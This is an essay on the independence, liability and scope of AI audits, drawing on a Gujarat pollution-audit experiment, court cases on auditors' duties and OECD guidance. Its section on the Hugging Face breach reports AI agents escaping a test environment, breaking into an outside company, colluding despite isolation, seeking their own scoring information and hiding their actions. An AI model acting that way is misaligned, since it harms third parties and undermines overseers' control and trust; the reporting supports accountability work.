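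The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor. It had also cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Making audits more truthful might have changed much less if nobody had punished the plants they exposed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers didn't assign it at random. They also argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor who received a generous fixed fee, and rechecks would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor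 more work.

### What could carry over to AI

Some of these reforms need only an authority to organise them. Others need something that two auditors would measure in the same way.

| Feature | Where it could work for AI | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditor | Most audits | Enough qualified auditors without ties to the company |
| Fixed fee from a pool | Most audits | Power to collect the money and a realistic estimate of the work |
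| Surprise rechecks | Selection rates, turbine exhaust, water use, the share of generated images that show abuse | An agreed measure and access to the same version of the system |
| Bonus for accuracy | The same measurable harms | Rechecks more reliable than the original audit |
| Penalties for bad results | Harms that the law limits | A criterion and a regulator willing to enforce it |

A second auditor could recalculate the hiring tool's impact ratio from the original logs. Repeating tests of the tool's behaviour would be harder. The typical recheck in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and a developer may update a model several times in that period, so the first auditor would have to preserve a copy of the version tested.

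Rechecks are of little use for questions of judgement. If two auditors disagree about whether a developer took reasonable care to prevent deepfakes, that doesn't show that either was dishonest. A bonus for agreement might even lead auditors to guess what the rechecker would decide. For these questions, having a second auditor review the reasoning and evidence is probably more useful than paying for matching answers.

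Gujarat's auditors also knew what to look for, because the law had already set limits on pollutants that harm people outside the plant. Changing who pays the auditor would make an audit of the hiring tool more reliable, but it wouldn't widen the audit's scope. Under the same reforms, the auditor would have less reason to misreport the impact ratio, but would still have no reason to find out what the contractor paid the labellers.

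The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a government could make companies pay or how strongly the companies would resist.

### Duties to people who didn't hire the auditor

An auditor might be more careful on behalf of the people an AI system harms if those people could sue the auditor. But an auditor's contract is with the client, and courts have been cautious about extending the auditor's duties to anyone else.

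The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 copies for Stern to show to banks and other creditors. The accounts showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares relied on the accounts when it lent Stern money, lost the money, and sued the accountants.

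Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim. He feared that a careless mistake could otherwise expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed Ultramares to pursue a fraud claim, which could cover certifying accounts without genuinely believing they were right.

Cardozo's worry also applies to AI audits. Suppose an auditor charges €100,000 to examine a hiring tool that screens a million people, and carelessly misses a fault that makes the tool wrongly reject 50,000 of them. If each could claim €2,000, the auditor would owe €100 million, a thousand times the fee. Auditors facing that risk might refuse the work, charge far more or accept only very narrow tasks.

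In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result. Caparo bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then took it over. It alleged that the audited accounts had shown a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had made a loss. The judges held that the auditors owed no duty to Caparo as an investor. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise management, not so that individuals could decide whether to buy shares.

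Under *Caparo*, an auditor owes a duty only if they could have foreseen the loss, the relationship with the claimant is close enough, and a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. A claim based on a report depends partly on whether the auditor knew that a particular person or group would probably rely on it for a particular purpose.

This emphasis on reliance suits lenders and investors better than the people AI harms. A rejected applicant has usually never seen the audit, let alone relied on it. The applicant is harmed because the employer or a regulator relied on it and left the tool in use. A better test for these people would be whom the audit was supposed to protect.

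The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that question in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had received breast implants from the French manufacturer PIP, which secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier PIP had chosen, had assessed the company's quality system under EU law. Its inspectors visited eight times in about nine years, always with notice, and never examined PIP's business records. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

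The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps needed to fulfil their obligations. The court also found that their role was to protect patients, but left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court later that year. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other women. A duty to protect patients therefore didn't give every patient a remedy.

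Schmitt was closer to a user than to a bystander, since the implants were in her body. Under the same reasoning, a woman depicted in a deepfake or a family living beside a gas turbine would have a weaker claim unless the law said the audit was meant to protect them too. Legislators could name such groups and cap the damages, which would answer much of Cardozo's objection. They would also have to require auditors to examine the relevant harms, because liability would otherwise give auditors a reason to leave those harms out of scope.

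### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

In August 2012, Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

The Italian company RINA had issued the certificate, relying on inspections by a local firm. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that the fire was arson, so better inspections alone could not have prevented it, but emergency exits have to work whatever the cause of a fire. RINA denied responsibility for the deaths.

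SA8000 was supposed to protect the workers, but they had no contract with the certifier. The factory could use the certificate to reassure foreign buyers, and a worker who knew about a locked door had no dependable way to challenge the certificate. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, later agreed to pay more than $5 million in compensation. A false certificate can be worse for a worker or a data labeller than no certificate, because a buyer who might have asked questions no longer sees a need to.

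### The breach of Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 shows that a company can control an inquiry without paying for it. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in running the test.

According to KQED, a public broadcaster, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public, but was still checking whether the agents had reached partners' or customers' data. Those partners and customers, who were even further removed from OpenAI, were also potential victims.

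OpenAI investigated the breach itself. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. This was an investigation, not an audit in the strict sense, because the investigators had no criterion against which to judge OpenAI.

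METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation with unusually deep access. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The team read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice and supplied more data when the team pointed out gaps.

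METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR could describe the terms of the arrangement, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so. That statement makes the redactions easier to trust, though readers can't check it.

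The investigators firmly concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test scored them. Some also tried to hide what they had done. Nearly all the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

Several questions that matter to outsiders were out of scope:

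- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
- how far the intrusion had reached
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate

The team also could not examine earlier incidents in training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its own account, admitted missing several warnings and described agents entering other outside systems. A reader of METR's findings alone would learn little about either.

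The team depended on OpenAI for its tools as well. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the team couldn't query it. There was far too much material for people to read, so the team used another OpenAI model to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR acknowledged that the model made mistakes and said it could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis.

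Even an auditor that charges nothing can depend on a company's goodwill for future access. METR disclosed that it relies on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. They wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, and suggested making it compulsory after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has called for companies to log such incidents and for independent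 researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation.

### California's lawsuit

California could investigate OpenAI without the company's invitation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) shows that the state had opened a formal investigation and then used its legal power to demand information. METR could only ask OpenAI for more data, although the company often provided it.

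California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

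California argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance. This legal claim concerns harm to the public at large, so it doesn't depend on a contract between OpenAI and the people at risk. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is a complaint about an externality.

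OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the breach. The court has not yet decided whether the state is right. According to Boone, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Neither order would by itself compensate Hugging Face.

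Hugging Face at least had engineers who could detect the attack and a public platform for announcing it. Most people harmed by an AI system have neither, and an attorney general can take up only a few cases.

### Remedies and what they cost

No single reform deals with every form of client control. Some reforms make an auditor more honest about the harms in scope, while others help outsiders bring new harms to the auditor's attention.

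| Remedy | What it would change | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The company can't shop for a lenient one | A poor match, or too few qualified auditors |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing one company | Higher fees and disputes over who pays |
| Duty to report to a regulator | The company can't bury a finding | Less candour from staff, and more work for the regulator |
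| Complaint channels | Harmed people can point out what the audit missed | Time spent on weak complaints, and silence from people unaware of the harm |
| Protection for outside researchers | People the company didn't choose can test its systems | Possible cover for careless or intrusive research |
| Oversight of auditors | Someone checks and disciplines the checkers | Another layer of cost, and a risk of rigid methods |

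Assigning auditors to companies is easiest where many auditors can do the same work. In Gujarat, more than 30 audit firms were active in each year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations could examine a frontier model in depth, and some need the developers' goodwill for their other research. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would reduce conflicts of interest but make experienced auditors scarcer for a while. A reasonable compromise is for a regulator to choose the auditor from a list of qualified firms, after letting the company object to any firm with a genuine conflict of interest.

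Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is a levy on developers' revenue. If five developers had combined revenue of €100 billion, a levy of 0.01% would raise €10 million, enough for five audits at €2 million each. Those developers could easily afford it, but the same system might be a heavy burden on a small firm that sells one hiring tool. The regulator would also have to set a realistic audit fee, because an underpaid auditor will cut corners no matter who pays.

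A duty to report directly to a regulator is easy to write into law but achieves little by itself. Gujarat's auditors already had this duty, but the regulator considered their figures so unreliable that it mostly reviewed them as a formality, which gave auditors little reason to improve them. Direct reporting is more valuable when audits are rechecked and the regulator has enough staff to act. For AI, it would also need to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

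Complaints can widen the scope of an audit, which none of the Gujarat reforms could do. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections in other fields often start with a complaint or a sign of high risk, because regulators can't inspect everyone. But hardly anyone complained about hiring tools in New York City, so a web form for complaints is not enough. Companies would have to tell people when a tool has affected them, and auditors would have to report how they handled the complaints. Unions and residents' groups could also complain on behalf of people who fear losing a job or who never learn which system harmed them.

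Outside researchers can look for harm without waiting for a complaint or a client. They may break a platform's terms of use, as the researchers who counted Grok's abusive images probably did. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that would protect good-faith research from legal action if the researchers follow accepted practices. These conditions matter because someone who copies private photographs to study abuse can hurt the people in them again. Even with this protection, researchers would still need a right of access to get a contractor's payroll or a hiring tool's logs.

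American accounting offers a model for overseeing auditors. After a series of scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for frontier AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. But under the American reform, companies still paid their own auditors, and Congress did not require them to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the securities regulator had supported such a rule.

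The threat of losing accreditation also works only if someone catches bad audits. Gujarat's regulator had the power to ban dishonest auditors long before the experiment, yet false reports were still common. An oversight body for AI would therefore need to repeat a random sample of audits, starting with harms that have an agreed measure. It could also review whom each auditor consulted and which complaints the auditor left out, since an auditor can get every figure right without contacting the people harmed.

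## How wide an audit should be

Even an independent auditor has to limit what an audit covers. A company that sells a chatbot and an image generator affects its users, the people in the images, the workers who label its data, the neighbours of its data centres and perhaps the job prospects of translators. Auditing all these effects could take years, while auditing only the chatbot's error rate would take weeks but leave out nearly everyone on that list.

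### The case for a narrow audit

The case for a narrow audit rests on four claims, each of them partly right.

An audit needs a criterion. If a developer has published a limit on its model's knowledge of weapons, an auditor can check whether the model exceeds it. But nobody has decided how many trainee translators a chatbot may displace, so an auditor could only describe the displacement or offer an opinion on it.

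Many of the harms that audits leave out can be judged against an existing criterion, such as a wage law or an air-quality limit. When a company makes only trivial claims, such as having thought about safety before a release, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge it against relevant standards, including informal best practice. If auditors may judge cybersecurity this way, they could judge data labelling this way too.

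*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) sets out a much wider audit, mainly for AI projects that claim to benefit society. Auditors interview the people behind a project about its governance, its model and data, and its social, environmental and economic effects, then rate the answers against a catalogue of criteria. One criterion is that the project has publicly explained why AI serves its purpose better than the alternatives. The method doesn't award a label or check legal compliance. Züger and colleagues don't believe an auditor can verify that a project is in the public interest, and they want the ratings to inform public debate. Criteria for a wide audit therefore exist, but they support a weaker conclusion than a legal limit does.

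**An audit should count only harm that can be traced to the developer being audited.** The audit ends in a conclusion about that one company, and it would be unfair to fail it for climate damage or unemployment that has many causes.

An auditor can assess a developer's conduct without tracing the damage it caused. Nobody can say which flood a developer's emissions made worse, but an auditor can measure the emissions and compare them with a target. Thomas and colleagues point out that the effect of training one model can seem insignificant, which makes it hard to hold any single organisation to account, although the combined effect of training all models is large.

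The auditor must be competent to judge each harm the audit covers. Someone who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks may know nothing about groundwater or payrolls.

However, no one person audits a large company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists, or that several organisations could audit a developer jointly. A hydrologist could join such a team as easily as a security expert. The size of the task is a bigger obstacle than the range of skills it requires. Thomas and colleagues cite the chip maker Intel, which took more than four years to understand its supply chain of over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries.

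**A wide but shallow audit gives false reassurance.** An auditor with 1,200 hours could spend 300 hours on each of four harms or 50 on each of 24. Fifty hours is perhaps enough to read the company's policies on a harm, but not to test whether anyone follows them. A reader who sees 24 headings and no serious problems may trust the company more than the work justifies.

A narrow audit can mislead in the same way. Thomas and colleagues note that a company could score highly for its treatment of workers while damaging the environment. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should look at the company as a whole, because they might otherwise examine the best-known product while staff use a riskier version internally, or find that the public service is secure while the model is stored on a poorly protected server. The same reasoning applies to kinds of harm, because a good result on one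 is weak evidence about the others.

The auditor can avoid both errors by studying some harms more closely than others and reporting how closely it studied each. Out of 1,200 hours, the four most serious harms might get 250 each, and the other 20 might get ten each, just enough to decide whether each needs a full audit. The report would state which harms the auditor tested, which it only read about, and which nobody examined.

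### Four risks for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose a scope between these extremes for audits of frontier developers. Auditors would focus on risks where harm can be "directly linked" to something the company did or failed to do. These risks include at least four categories. The outsiders in the last column are examples.

| Category | What it includes | An outsider it could harm |
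|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, large-scale disinformation, sexual images made without consent | A woman depicted in a deepfake |
| Unintended system behaviour | Serious accidents, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files | A company that owned the files |
| Information security | Theft of a model, research or customer data; sabotage | A patient whose doctor typed their details into a chatbot |
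| Emergent social phenomena | Addiction, emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm linked to AI use | The child of a dependent user |

This scope is wider than some laws require. According to Brundage and colleagues' own comparison, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover emergent social phenomena, and the EU's code of practice covers them only partly.

To check the list, they reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered all but two kinds of incident. Some didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, which are highly capable but not general-purpose. Others didn't cause very significant harm, such as a machine-learning book with invented citations.

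The check is useful for sudden events, but it can't show that the list is complete. The database contains few slow or hidden harms, so a list that leaves them out will still fit it. The first exception is also broader than it sounds, because it would exclude a hiring tool built on a small specialised model, however many applicants the tool wrongly rejected.

Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave structural risks out of the design. Their examples are the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI for analytical work, economic transformation in general, and society's growing vulnerability to power cuts as more of it runs on AI. They distinguish these from emergent social phenomena, which are connected to specific, identifiable systems. An auditor can examine the chatbot a teenager has become dependent on, but has no obvious system to start with when a whole profession forgets how to work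 without chatbots.

They don't oppose audits of structural risks, and they suggest companies could publish information to help others address those risks. They also expect the right scope to change, and say a reader could prefer a different scope and still accept the rest of their proposal. It would therefore be wrong to cite their list as an argument that the omitted harms don't matter.

Some harms that the list leaves out would pass the direct-link test. For example, the gas turbines near Memphis have a known operator, and researchers have measured the pollution above them. That link is closer than an auditor could establish in many cases of emotional dependence. The list omits air pollution because the proposal concerns the safety and security of AI.

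### The case for covering the supply chain

Thomas and colleagues argue that assurance should cover every stage of an AI system, from mining the raw materials to its use. Existing methods mostly examine harm to individuals once a system is in use, so a company can call a system ethical when no one has examined the cobalt, data labelling or electricity that went into it. They argue that principles such as fairness and transparency also apply when a developer buys data or chips.

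Because laptops share much of this supply chain, Thomas and colleagues would place AI audits inside a company's existing supply-chain checks. The company would check its hardware suppliers once for all its products, so an auditor wouldn't visit a cobalt mine for every new model. The AI audit would add what is specific to AI, such as emissions from training and the pay of data labellers.

Current practice is far from this kind of wide audit. One study found that Microsoft's sustainability reports acknowledged issues with AI but barely discussed specific harms. Wider audits could also burden small companies that can't afford certification.

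Hartmann and colleagues support a wider scope more tentatively. They suggest that audits may need to include ecological harm, because AI systems depend on natural resources as well as on people and machines. They also find it hard to draw a clear line between narrow and broad audits. A bias test, for instance, can stand alone or be part of an impact assessment.

The supply-chain argument shows that these harms deserve examination, but not how far one company's responsibility extends. A developer can find out what its labelling contractor pays its workers, but it has much less influence over a mine that sells to a refinery that sells to a chip maker's supplier.

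### Cause, contribute or directly linked

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a test that can cover these different distances. Its guidance for companies that develop or use AI distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in a harm. The guidance isn't written as an audit standard, but an auditor could use it as one.

| Involvement | Meaning | Example | What the company should do |
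|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | A developer trains a model on users' private data without proper notice, and the model leaks it | Stop, prevent and remedy the harm |
| Contributes | It adds substantially to the harm along with others, or makes it easier or more attractive for someone else to cause it | A developer sells software for monitoring workers, without enough safeguards, to a company already fined for union busting | Stop its contribution, remedy its part and press the others to act |
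| Is directly linked | Another organisation causes the harm, but a business relationship connects it to the company's operations, products or services | A developer buys medical images from a contractor whose labellers suffer psychological harm | Press the contractor to prevent or reduce the harm |

The meaning of "causes" follows BSR's *A Human Rights Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, which describes involvement as a spectrum. A company's position on that spectrum can change. In the OECD's example, a developer that keeps buying from the contractor and does nothing about conditions there may eventually contribute to the harm.

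Whether the developer of the monitoring software contributed to the harm depends largely on what it could have known. In a second version of the example, a university gets the same software for a study of productivity, then secretly uses it on its own staff. The OECD doesn't consider the developer a contributor here, because the stated use was unlikely to cause harm and the university gave no sign of being a risky customer.

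The main advantage for an auditor is that each kind of involvement comes with its own duty. The auditor can include the labellers by asking whether a developer has pressed its contractor to improve their conditions, without holding the developer responsible for everything the contractor does.

The test requires a contribution to be "substantial", which excludes minor or trivial ones, but the guidance gives no figure for this threshold. The test also assumes that somebody has already identified the harm. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a civil society response, welcomes the risk-based approach but criticises the final text for failing to identify AI's many human and environmental risks.

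### A deepfake, a power bill and a lost skill

Suppose a student uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The student causes the harm. Whether the developer contributes to it depends on its safeguards and on what it could foresee, since the OECD expects companies to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A generator that undresses people on request clearly makes the harm easier. If the developer blocks such requests and the student gets around the block with an unusual trick, the developer is probably only linked to the harm. It moves closer to contributing if it learns of the trick and doesn't block it. An auditor can test this by submitting requests and checking how quickly the developer acts on complaints.

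Higher electricity bills are harder to fit into an audit's scope. The OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies cover consumer interests and the environment, according to *OECD Publishes Responsible AI Due Diligence Guidance for Multinational Enterprise*, a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. But the households paying those bills are the utility's customers, not the developer's, and an auditor would first have to decide when a higher price counts as a harm.

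Suppose a utility charges households $100 million for power lines that only data centres need. If one operator accounts for $60 million of this, it contributes substantially to the harm, and a developer that rents space from it is directly linked to that harm. The developer could press the operator to pay for its own lines. If 50 operators each account for $2 million, they could all call their shares minor, and a test of "substantial" contribution could miss the harm even though households pay the same amount.

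How much a loss of skills matters depends on where it happens. If a hospital has software read every scan and gives its junior doctors no practice, they may lose the skill or never gain it, and patients could suffer when the software fails. An auditor can test for this by asking the doctors to read a sample of scans unaided and comparing the results with those from earlier years.

The test is much less useful to an auditor when it is applied to a whole profession. A developer has a business relationship with the translation agencies that use its chatbot, so it may be linked to their decision to stop hiring beginners. But the auditor has no criterion for judging the effect, because the agencies break no rule by hiring fewer people and nobody has decided how many trainees the profession needs. Each developer's part may also be small. It would be more useful for a public body to count trainees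 every year and regularly test how well translators work without AI.

### One audit or several

These cases suggest dividing the work, but one argument for keeping it together is that an auditor who examines every harm can notice when a remedy for one makes another worse. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a developer that switches to renewable energy for training, which may require lithium-ion batteries and so increase demand for cobalt from exploitative mines. Separate carbon and labour auditors could each approve their own part and miss the connection.

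| Arrangement | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of one company | Tests conduct against a rule, using confidential records | Totals across many companies |
| Public impact assessment | Examines a project before approval and lets residents object | Harm far from the site, and what happens after approval |
| Monitoring of a sector | Follows totals and trends | Which company did what |
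| One audit of everything | Finds conflicts between remedies | Detail, unless it has a very large budget |

Cost favours a division. If ten developers use the same grid and each one's auditor spends €200,000 estimating the effect on bills, the work costs €2 million and produces ten partial answers. A regulator might spend €500,000 on one study of the whole grid and give all ten auditors the result. (The figures are invented.)

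Deployers should assess only their own use of a system. The retail chain knows who applies for its jobs and what its recruiters do with the scores, so it can start from the harms its hiring tool might cause and work backwards to what would prevent them. It is badly placed to judge whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, or whether shared models are shutting people out of the labour market. If asked to assess such systemic risks, it would probably copy pages from the developer. The chain should involve applicants and employment specialists in assessing its own use, because they may recognise harms that its managers don't.

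Brundage and colleagues see their audits as one layer in a similar arrangement. An audit of a developer improves many products at once, since other companies build on its models, but Brundage and colleagues also want separate assessments for particular sectors and high-risk uses. Thomas and colleagues would add public monitoring, modelled on the European Environment Agency, an EU body that gives the public and legislators independent information about the environment. Such a body could show that a total across companies is rising even while each one reports progress, though it couldn't pass or fail any of them.

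For sexual deepfakes, different auditors could check the safeguards at each stage. Whoever assembles the training data can remove known abusive images with help from organisations that victims trust. The developer can test what its model produces. Platforms can take down deepfakes that are still posted, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 American law, requires when a victim notifies them. A single auditor would struggle to check all these steps well, because each needs different access and expertise.

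### What could still fall between them

Dividing the work creates borders, and some harms lie on them.

- **Small shares of a large harm.** Each of the 50 data-centre operators passes its own audit. A regulator that monitors the grid sees the $100 million but may have no power to make any of them pay.
- **Harm from models without a controlling company.** Brundage and colleagues concentrate on models that developers keep on their own servers. If a developer publishes a model and an anonymous hobbyist modifies it to make nude images, there may be no client left to audit.
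- **Workers abroad.** A company audit may stop at the direct contractor, which passes the labelling to a smaller firm in another country. The developer's own government doesn't monitor wages there, and a public assessment of the developer's data centre wouldn't ask about them.
- **Systems that interfere with each other.** Each developer's auditor tests only that developer's system, and the platform where the systems meet may have no auditor at all.
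- **Slow changes.** An annual audit compares this year with last year, so a skill that declines by 2% a year may never look alarming. After 20 years, a third of it is gone.

A public body could reduce these gaps by keeping a list of known harms and naming who examines each one. Company auditors would have to report any serious harm they found outside their scope, and the body would assign it to another auditor, a regulator or a monitoring programme. The body would also receive complaints that nobody considered their responsibility. The list would need to include harms that nobody currently examines, which companies and regulators would have most reason to leave out.
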